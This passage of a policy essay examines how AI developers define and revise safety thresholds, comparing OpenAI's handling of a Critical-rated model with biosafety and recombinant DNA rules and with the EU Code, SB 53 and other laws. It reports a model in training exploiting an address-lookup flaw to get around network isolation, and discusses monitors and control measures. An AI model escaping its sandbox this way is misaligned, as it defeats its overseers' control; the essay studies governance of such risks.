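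OpenAI could offer the weak defence that the halt applies only to models that have reached Critical, and that it didn't conclude Astra had until September. In its May document, OpenAI had said that, out of caution, it treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The 2023 version would have left even less room for this defence, because a forecast was enough to trigger the halt.

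A better answer is that the August controls were the missing specification. Only work that met them could continue, which is roughly the rule OpenAI followed. But on this view, OpenAI published the controls within a day of finding a possible Critical model. Although it had been tightening security since July, a halt that a company can end this quickly gives much less protection than readers would expect from the wording.

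### Whether the threshold constrained the decision

The threshold's effect is hard to separate from the break-in's. OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, and it would probably have tightened its security that summer even without a framework.

The threshold did lead to some measures. After the July break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools and required its strictest security for Astra work. It also kept the strongest hacking features from ordinary customers. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing as the activity it covered, and OpenAI said the security work had greatly delayed its research.

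The early threshold seems to have made OpenAI admit that Astra was dangerous and spend time and money addressing the danger. It did much less to determine how good the protections had to be, which OpenAI decided in the 27 days between learning that Astra might be Critical and releasing it. Critics of late definition had worried about this situation, in which a company must decide what protections are enough when it already has a valuable model ready.

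OpenAI doesn't seem to have learned much from waiting about which kinds of safeguards it needed. Its 2025 framework already listed sandboxes, limits on internet access, encryption, and AI monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, though it offered many of these only as examples for High models. The August controls mostly strengthened or extended these safeguards. OpenAI did learn where they were missing. Before the break-in, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left out some training and testing that used tools.

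OpenAI could therefore have written a partial Critical standard in April 2025. For instance, it could have required that a model with such abilities be monitored whenever it used tools, and that no single failure let it reach the internet. It adopted both goals in 2026, and neither depended on knowing much about Astra. Some details did have to wait, such as how quickly staff must respond to an alarm. OpenAI later expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

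A written standard wouldn't have guaranteed good security. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to get around OpenAI's network isolation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident prompted this stop, which was broader than the one in August, even though no model had crossed a new threshold. Thresholds describe what a model can do, so they are a poor guide to whether the protections around it work.

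### Another set of thresholds

After Astra, OpenAI began moving towards the argument standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposes that developers document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It treats full safety cases as a future aim and says OpenAI was still working on a framework to make these practices official.

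On 5 November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Two months after first using the Critical label, OpenAI was selling a model with that rating to selected customers. Few readers of the 2023 framework would have expected this, but it may be reasonable, since defenders need to find these flaws before attackers do.

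Later that month, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the group was responsible for assessing the safeguards for each covered release, so OpenAI will need to clarify in its new framework whether the group still has that responsibility.

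Outsiders were also beginning to check OpenAI's work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors to get deep access to its models and systems. METR is to study, among other things, alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements came the same week California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

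On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed new capability thresholds for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to cross one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the two did not specify how anyone would enforce these limits or what governments would do.

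This time OpenAI gave some idea of the safeguards in advance. To pass the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models, which OpenAI had found harder as the models improved. Companies can start working towards this now, and it addresses a weakness that OpenAI found in Astra.

The thresholds would be harder to check. OpenAI wants to base them largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without getting closer to the next threshold. OpenAI published its models' scores to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't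 verify them.

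## Biosafety levels and the recombinant DNA rules

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels for dangerous germs, which mostly cover organisms people can already study. In the 1970s, American biologists faced a problem more like Anthropic's when they wrote safety rules for genetically altered organisms that nobody had made yet. They started with strict rules and loosened them within three years.

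### How the four levels work

A biosafety level is a fixed set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features. At level 1, people handle microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, and most of the rules are ordinary hygiene. Level 2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or spray. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, so air must flow into the laboratory rather than out. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

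Biologists rank the organisms separately, in four risk groups. *Risk Groups*, a safety page from St. Olaf College in the United States, advises "Don't Do It!" for the highest group.

A group 3 germ usually goes into a level 3 laboratory, but the level also depends on the work. Growing a germ in large volumes, making it airborne or changing its genes can require more protection. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, lets laboratories raise or lower the level after a risk assessment. For many experiments with altered DNA, a committee at the institution must approve the chosen level (NIH 2024). A laboratory needs NIH's permission to go below the federal minimum.

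People often choose a laboratory's safety level without considering how the organism will be used. In a draft of its laboratory manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that earlier editions had led readers to think an organism's risk group directly determined the laboratory's level. Use matters for AI too, since a chatbot might need stricter safeguards if customers can retrain it than if they can only ask it questions.

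The main American biosafety manual dates from 1984. Its sixth edition, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH, is advisory, and its editors say that no single document could cover every combination of risks and protections. According to Potts's slides on the new edition, which have the same title, the previous revision was in 2009 and work on the next began in mid-2015. Such long gaps are tolerable because officials can usually assign a new germ to an existing level without rewriting the manual. The levels are also worth describing in detail because a great many laboratories use them, and such wide use is Kaplow's condition for preferring a rule to a standard.

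### A new virus in an existing level

In March 2020, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) recommended biosafety level 2 for diagnostic work that didn't involve growing SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and level 3 for growing it. In May, NIH told the biosafety committees at its institutions to start their risk assessments by treating the virus as risk group 3.

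Officials could also combine parts of two levels. CDC allowed laboratories to concentrate the virus from sewage in a level 2 room with one-way airflow if they took level 3 precautions, including respiratory protection.

Several federal agencies later reviewed research on the virus, immunity in the population, and the available vaccines and treatments. On 20 December 2024, CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) lowered the minimum biosafety level to 2, even for growing the virus. NIH also moved the virus to risk group 2, where it already listed most coronaviruses, according to its *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*. The stricter federal guidance had lasted about four and a half years. Institutions could still set stricter rules, and UCLA required extra precautions for work with the virus outside living animals.

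The new virus did not require a level 5 because the ways it could escape from a laboratory were already known. Filtered air and a sealed cabinet work against many viruses. Protections against the theft of model weights similarly work for many models, but no existing manual has a level for a model that might be hiding its intentions.

The virus also moved down partly because circumstances around it had changed. Anthropic allowed for this in a 2023 footnote, which said that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available.

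### Strict rules for organisms nobody had made

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. For instance, they can cut a gene out of a frog's DNA and insert it into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972, and some soon worried that they might accidentally create a new disease.

*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by Talbot, an NIH official, describes the response. In 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments, asked NIH to write guidelines, and called for an international conference. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California.

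The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the research should go ahead behind suitable barriers. It called for standards of protection that would be "greater at the beginning" and change as scientists learned more. Experiments were sorted into four classes of risk, from minimal to high, but these assignments were interim and would need to move up or down with experience. The statement recommended postponing a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

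The participants also planned for the rules to change. They named the questions scientists most needed to answer, such as whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab and whether the added DNA would help them survive. In one case they specified what would justify a looser rule. Scientists could start copying certain purified pieces of virus DNA under moderate-risk precautions, then move to low-risk precautions once safer host bacteria became available.

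NIH's advisory committee held its first meeting the day after the conference and proposed guidelines in December 1975. NIH's director discussed them with scientists and members of the public in February, and NIH announced the final version on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, though other federal agencies soon adopted them.

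NIH banned some experiments outright. For the rest, it specified how secure the laboratory had to be, on a scale from P1 to P4.

| Physical level | Main protection |
|---|---|
| P1 | The practices of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that staff reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

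The rules also specified how weak the host organism had to be. At EK1, the lowest level of biological containment, scientists used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, they had to weaken it further, for example by making it die in sunlight or depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to send NIH data on how well the weakened strain survived. The advisory committee had to approve the data, so scientists couldn't certify their own strains as safe.

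### What loosened the rules, and who decided

In June 1977, experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the K-12 strain of E. coli was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA couldn't turn it into a pathogen. Most experiments used this strain, so this conclusion removed much of the worry about the field.

NIH still took another 18 months to change the rules. It published a first draft that September, held a public meeting in December and consulted more experts about viruses and plant diseases. In July 1978 it published a 136-page second draft, which explained each proposed change and why NIH had rejected others. It mailed this draft to more than 2,500 people, allowed 60 days for replies, received 170 comments and held a public hearing. The revision, issued on 22 December 1978, lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones.

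After that, NIH revised the guidelines more often, about every three months. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting where the advisory committee voted on it, and an NIH official then made and published the final decision. By 1983, NIH had exempted many more experiments.

The evidence came partly from experiments designed to measure the risk and partly from experience. NIH didn't propose a plan for its risk-assessment programme until April 1979, after the first big loosening of the rules. By 1983, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of copies of recombinant DNA, and Talbot wrote that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

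His account is that of an insider, since he was deputy director of the NIH institute whose director had made the final decisions since 1981. NIH was also not neutral, because it funded much of the research it regulated, and all 14 original members of its advisory committee were scientists. The committee itself asked for outsiders and gained two in 1976. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. It also required each local committee to include at least two people with no connection to the institution.

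People without scientific training could judge such questions too. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It asked a board to consider whether the research should be allowed. The members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

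The rules did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 NIH added a way for companies to comply voluntarily, and many submitted information about their work. These companies were in much the same position as AI developers with voluntary frameworks, except that they had not written the rules themselves.

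### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic's objection that biosafety covers existing pathogens applies less to the recombinant DNA rules, because NIH wrote them before most of the organisms existed.

However, K-12 was the same bacterium in 1983 as in 1977, so the reassuring findings about it stayed true. An AI developer's next model will probably be more capable than its last, so millions of harmless conversations with the old one are weak evidence of what the new one could do. The evidence in biology also happened to be reassuring. If it had been alarming, NIH would have had to tighten its rules against the wishes of the scientists it funded, and this history doesn't show how well it would have done that.

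NIH also had more time. Eighteen months passed between the Falmouth meeting and the revised guidelines. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 32-fold in that time, and a public body that took that long to respond to a new model would be several generations behind. Quarterly revisions like those NIH made after 1978 would be much more useful, but NIH could make them only because it had already set up the committee and the procedure.

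Revising a rule slowly does less harm if the rule starts out strict. While NIH deliberated, some scientists had to do harmless experiments in needlessly expensive laboratories, or wait. If NIH had started with lax rules and the fears had been justified, people might have caught a new disease before the rules were tightened.

Strict early rules also put a fairly small burden on biologists. Most experiments could continue, and every laboratory with NIH money had to follow the same rules, so careful scientists didn't fall behind careless ones in other funded laboratories. An AI company that can't meet a strict security standard might have to stop altogether while its competitors continue. This difference seriously limits the comparison and suggests that strict early rules work best when they apply to everyone.

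The recombinant DNA rules still show that people can write a strict rule under deep uncertainty and loosen it later for good reasons, provided that someone other than the regulated party judges those reasons. Anthropic's argument for narrowing its ASL-3 security requirement in May 2025 may have been as sound as the Falmouth argument. But NIH had to explain itself to thousands of interested people before it acted, and it had no product whose release depended on the decision.

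American biosafety officials still work this way when the danger is high. In August 2026, NIH proposed a policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines. NIH (2026) compares the proposal with the current rules, under which NIH must approve any lowering of containment. The proposal would let local committees lower containment for risk group 2 organisms, but NIH would still decide first requests for groups 3 and 4. If an organism is too new to have a listed level, the institution would have to ask NIH for one and couldn't approve the research until NIH answered (full text in NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026).

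A separate policy covers dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make germs more harmful. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* explains that federal funding for this work stays suspended until agencies publish their guidance and set up an independent review body. OpenAI, by contrast, could end its promised halt at the Critical level without outside approval.

### Regulation that plans its own revision

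NIH's quarterly revisions were unusual. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that revise their rules by plan instead of waiting for a disaster. A programme qualified if the agency had committed in advance to re-examining an existing rule from scratch and someone systematically gathered new evidence for that review. Only five of the 32 candidates, which were mostly in environment, health and safety, met both conditions.

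For more than half of the programmes, the authors couldn't confirm that the reviews had happened or that they involved substantive changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the authors couldn't confirm that any were kept. Other programmes either changed rules without gathering evidence or gathered evidence but left the rules alone. The highway safety agency produced a series of reports on how well its old rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any rule it had adjusted as a result.

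In all five successful programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who changed the rule.

| Programme | Who assesses the evidence | Who changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research staff, checked by outside scientists | The head of the EPA |
| Aircraft safety | The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents | The Federal Aviation Administration |
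| Drug safety | Staff who monitor side effects after approval | The Food and Drug Administration |
| Human nutrition | Independent scientific panels | Agencies that set food labels and dietary advice |
| Animal nutrition | Independent scientific panels | State governments that regulate animal feed |

The air quality programme was the most developed. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review its standards every five years, and it later paid for a ten-year research effort on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. The EPA first regulated visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and then those smaller than 2.5, as studies showed that the smaller particles did the most harm. It tightened some of its standards and relaxed others. It repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders.

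McCray and colleagues found that the pressure to revise had come from outside the agencies. Congress made the accident investigators independent after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft in 1974 and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting a fix. McCray and colleagues also thought that a planned review encourages research, since few people will pay to study a question that an agency has already closed.

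Five cases from an informal search can't prove that these features make revision work. The paper counted only programmes that gathered new evidence, so the successful ones necessarily did. Separate roles and outside pressure weren't part of the definition, so they are more informative, but the paper doesn't compare the five with the failures on either point.

Agencies had understandable reasons to avoid planned revision. Officials feared that people would resist complying with a rule that might soon change, and that the agency would look weak if it reversed itself. Some said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones. AI companies revise their frameworks more readily, but they are much further from having different people judge the evidence and revise the policy. Anthropic's chief executive helps judge the evidence about a model and also proposes changes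 to the policy.

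## Laws and codes that govern how company frameworks change

Companies write their own frameworks and can change them. A government that wants to regulate these frameworks can set minimum contents, require companies to get permission for changes, or require them to disclose what they changed and why. By December 2026, governments had mostly chosen disclosure. The European Union had also set some minimum contents, and none of the main rules required permission for changes.

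### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to set thresholds for acceptable risk. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks.

Tech Monitor reported that each company would define its own thresholds with input from outsiders, such as governments or independent watchdogs, and that the full definitions were due before a summit in France in early 2025. That date was fixed, unlike Anthropic's deadline for defining ASL-4. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company could later change its thresholds. A few of the frameworks that METR compared still had no capability thresholds.

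### The European code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The chapter's drafters expected it to concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

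A company that signs the Code must divide each serious danger into tiers, much like the capability thresholds in other frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and must include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". A company may use other criteria for some dangers, but not for those the Code singles out, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

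This requirement is close to a legal version of the next-level-only design. Suppose Alder has written two tiers for biological weapons and its current chatbot has reached the first. If its next chatbot reaches the second, Alder has no unreached tier left and must write a third. The EU published the requirement in July 2025, just over three months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next level's evaluations.

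The Code also covers safeguards, which Anthropic's detailed 2023 commitments had left out. For every tier, a company must give a "high-level description" of the protections that tier would need. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must explain its assumptions.

I think the forecast is the most useful part. If Alder expects to reach the next tier in 12 months but its planned security will take 18 months to build, the EU's AI Office can ask what Alder will do during the six-month gap. A company that promises only to define a level before reaching it doesn't have to reveal such a gap.

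However, companies still choose where to put their tiers. Alder could set its next tier so high that no model would reach it for years, and a dangerous model could then arrive without triggering it. The Code provides some protection, because Alder must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and must apply a safety margin in case tests are weak or people get around safeguards. But the AI Office would have to judge whether the justification was good enough.

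A high-level description can also contain very little detail. OpenAI's May 2026 governance document gives no specific safeguards for its third tier. A strict reading of the Code would require OpenAI to add at least a security goal for that tier.

A company can change its framework without permission, but it must record how and why in a changelog. It must give the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving the change. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if a serious incident or something else suggests that the framework no longer works. In each review, the company must look 12 months ahead and list any occasions when it broke its own rules.

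The main limit on weakening a framework is that it must remain at least "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond what providers accept as best practice. A company can therefore drop a useless test, but would find it harder to defend dropping a protection its competitors still use. Georgetown University's CSET judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely.

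The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies need only publish a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information. This would make a dispute like the one over ASL-4 harder for outsiders to follow, although an official with the full text could settle it more easily.

The Code itself will also need updating. Its drafters recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will grow a hundredfold between reviews. The Code leaves most of the technical detail to company frameworks, which can change much faster, so the long gap between reviews is less serious.

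### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) relies mainly on disclosure. Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors.

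This is a minimum list of subjects, with little about what a developer must say on each. The thresholds "may include" several tiers but don't have to, and nothing requires a tier that no model has reached. Alder could apparently comply with a single threshold that its models had already crossed, as long as it described its approach to the other subjects.

The law defines catastrophic risk more exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Anthropic and OpenAI use far higher figures, starting at thousands of deaths. The law also excludes harm from information that people can already get elsewhere. This exclusion doesn't apply if the only other sources are AI models, so Alder can't rely on it just because a rival's model gives out the same information.

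A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

In 2024, Karnofsky urged policymakers to allow for this kind of continuous revision. California's approach suits a subject in which many early rules will be wrong. Alder can fix a bad test without waiting for the legislature, and its critics can see what it changed.

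California punishes companies for breaking promises but not for failing to make them. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer that doesn't comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. Alder takes on legal risk if it promises that staff will investigate every serious alarm within 30 minutes, but very little if it promises an "appropriate" response. Its lawyers will probably prefer the vaguer promise. The duty to comply makes existing promises more reliable, but it may make companies less willing to write precise ones about models they haven't built.

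Earlier drafts were stricter. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves one that required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The California State Assembly's committee analysis says that legislators dropped the audits to address opposition. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update a key definition by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. This separates the people who gather evidence from those who change the rule, as in the older programmes that successfully revised their regulations.

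### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic lists it with SB 53 among the laws that require developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill SB 315 is best known for its audits. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes all three as transparency bills. They require companies to have a framework and expose it to scrutiny, but companies can still rewrite it.

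An audit can be a much stronger check than publication because the auditor may see evidence that the public can't. Its value for future safety levels depends on what the auditor has to assess. Under California's abandoned draft, the auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. If the Illinois audits work the same way, an auditor could catch Alder ignoring its framework but not weakening it first. To detect that change, the auditor would have to assess whether the framework was adequate or compare it with last year's version.

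### Weakening a level a month before a model arrives

Suppose Alder's framework requires security against state-backed thieves for any chatbot that can replace a leading weapons specialist. None of Alder's current chatbots can do this, but the next one, planned for release on 30 June 2027, probably can. On 1 June, Alder lowers the requirement to security against ordinary criminals.

| Rule | What Alder must do about the change | Who can object |
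|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nothing specific, though it has still promised not to release a model whose risks it can't sufficiently reduce | Anyone, but nobody can enforce the promise |
| EU Code | Explain the change in a changelog, give the AI Office the new text by 8 June, and justify the model's remaining risk | The AI Office, including on the ground that the new requirement is too weak |
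| SB 53 | Publish the new text and a justification by 1 July | The Attorney General, if Alder publishes late, misleads people or breaks the new rule |

Under the Code, the AI Office would have about three weeks to study the change before the release. In California, the public might learn of it a day after the release. Waiting that long would be risky for Alder, because it has a legal duty to comply with its published framework, which would still contain the old requirement. A careful lawyer would tell Alder to publish the change first. Anthropic's 2023 policy was clearer, since it required the company to publish a change before acting on it.

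The EU's three weeks also depend on Alder making the change early. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If the Code had existed then, Anthropic could have waited until the day before the release to give the AI Office the new text.

New York's law would be in force by then and would also require Alder to have a public framework. An Illinois auditor who checked only compliance would find no fault with Alder if it met its new, weaker requirement.

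SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the Attorney General, even if the company hasn't broken the law. Someone on Alder's security team could therefore report that the new requirement was dangerous, but the Attorney General would still need to find a violation before seeking a penalty under SB 53.

Shareholders would have less influence. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, examines who could stop a release at Anthropic. An outside investor would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year to enforce the agreement behind the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Sharma recommends that any company overriding a pause name the person responsible and record the reasons before the release. California could similarly require companies to publish any looser rule at least a month before it takes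 effect.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic addresses the requirements of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code in a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its RSP, which it still describes as voluntary. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document it wrote to address its legal duties.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic for this arrangement. He thinks it shows that a company will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real" if it needs to. He worries that companies could do the same with any risk report the law required.

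Companies can have good reasons to keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own policy. The laws cover particular subjects, and officials can more easily check a document organized around them. Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced future levels with arguments for safety, but the EU Code still requires measurable tiers for the main dangers. A company might also publish more ambitious goals if missing one doesn't break the law.

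But separating the compliance framework from the RSP may also weaken SB 53. If the law covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic can remove a promise from its RSP without having to publish a justification, and breaking the RSP doesn't violate the law. Anthropic did explain its February 2026 rewrite at length, but on this reading SB 53 didn't require it to.

A court might not accept that view. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP fairly well. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely set a goal and later missed it would probably not violate the law.

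A company can also meet the legal requirements without having a good framework. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that anyone may use, based mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with the rules and said it didn't believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026, no regulator appeared to have publicly penalised a company for weakening a future safety level. California had sued OpenAI over incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in, but that complaint was about losing control of AI agents, not rewriting a framework. Courts had not yet settled what counts as a material modification, or whether a company's voluntary policy is part of its legal framework.

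The system is also still new. Models released before August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California's first annual report on safety incidents isn't due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. But the state receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that developers use internally, so officials may know more than the public.

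Europe's rules depend especially on capable officials, because someone has to judge whether a framework is state of the art. The Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments and working out their implications for the Office. A company could send every update on time and still face little resistance if officials didn't have time to read it properly.

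### Proposals for rules that rise with risk

Anthropic's February 2026 plans included proposals for a "regulatory ladder", policies that become stricter as risk increases. Later that year it published a legislative framework that would require outside testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let a government agency block or withdraw a model. The Decoder reports that companies would still publish their own safety frameworks, but officials would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Coverage would depend on computing power at first and eventually on measures of what models can do.

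On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improving AI, and limits on the pace of frontier AI development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess the risks when they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Outside evaluators would have access much like an employee's, under a system similar to bank supervision.

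The speed limit Amodei wants in law would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a company couldn't use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun a voluntary experiment with a 14-day wait, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

The last principle bears most directly on future safety levels. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block a company from training or deploying a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. He would leave the details until later, as Anthropic did with ASL-4, but the agency would write them instead of the company. Alder could still weaken its own framework on 1 June, but that wouldn't change the agency's threshold.

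This seems to me a much better way to leave a level undefined, provided the agency has enough expertise and independence. It would also need a deadline or a cautious default. Otherwise, a company could reach a dangerous capability before the agency had written the threshold for it, and the agency would have to rely on its general power to block unacceptable risks.

Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Liability would then discourage a company from adopting a weak legal standard as its own, because the company could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

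Some critics consider the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a ban would set the highest level in advance by forbidding anyone to reach it, but someone would still have to define "too powerful" precisely enough to test.

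Either approach will be difficult to get through Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, the Democrats had 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, so an override would need considerable Republican support. Wiblin expects that winning that support would be hard at current levels of concern, or would mean weakening the rules until they were of little use.
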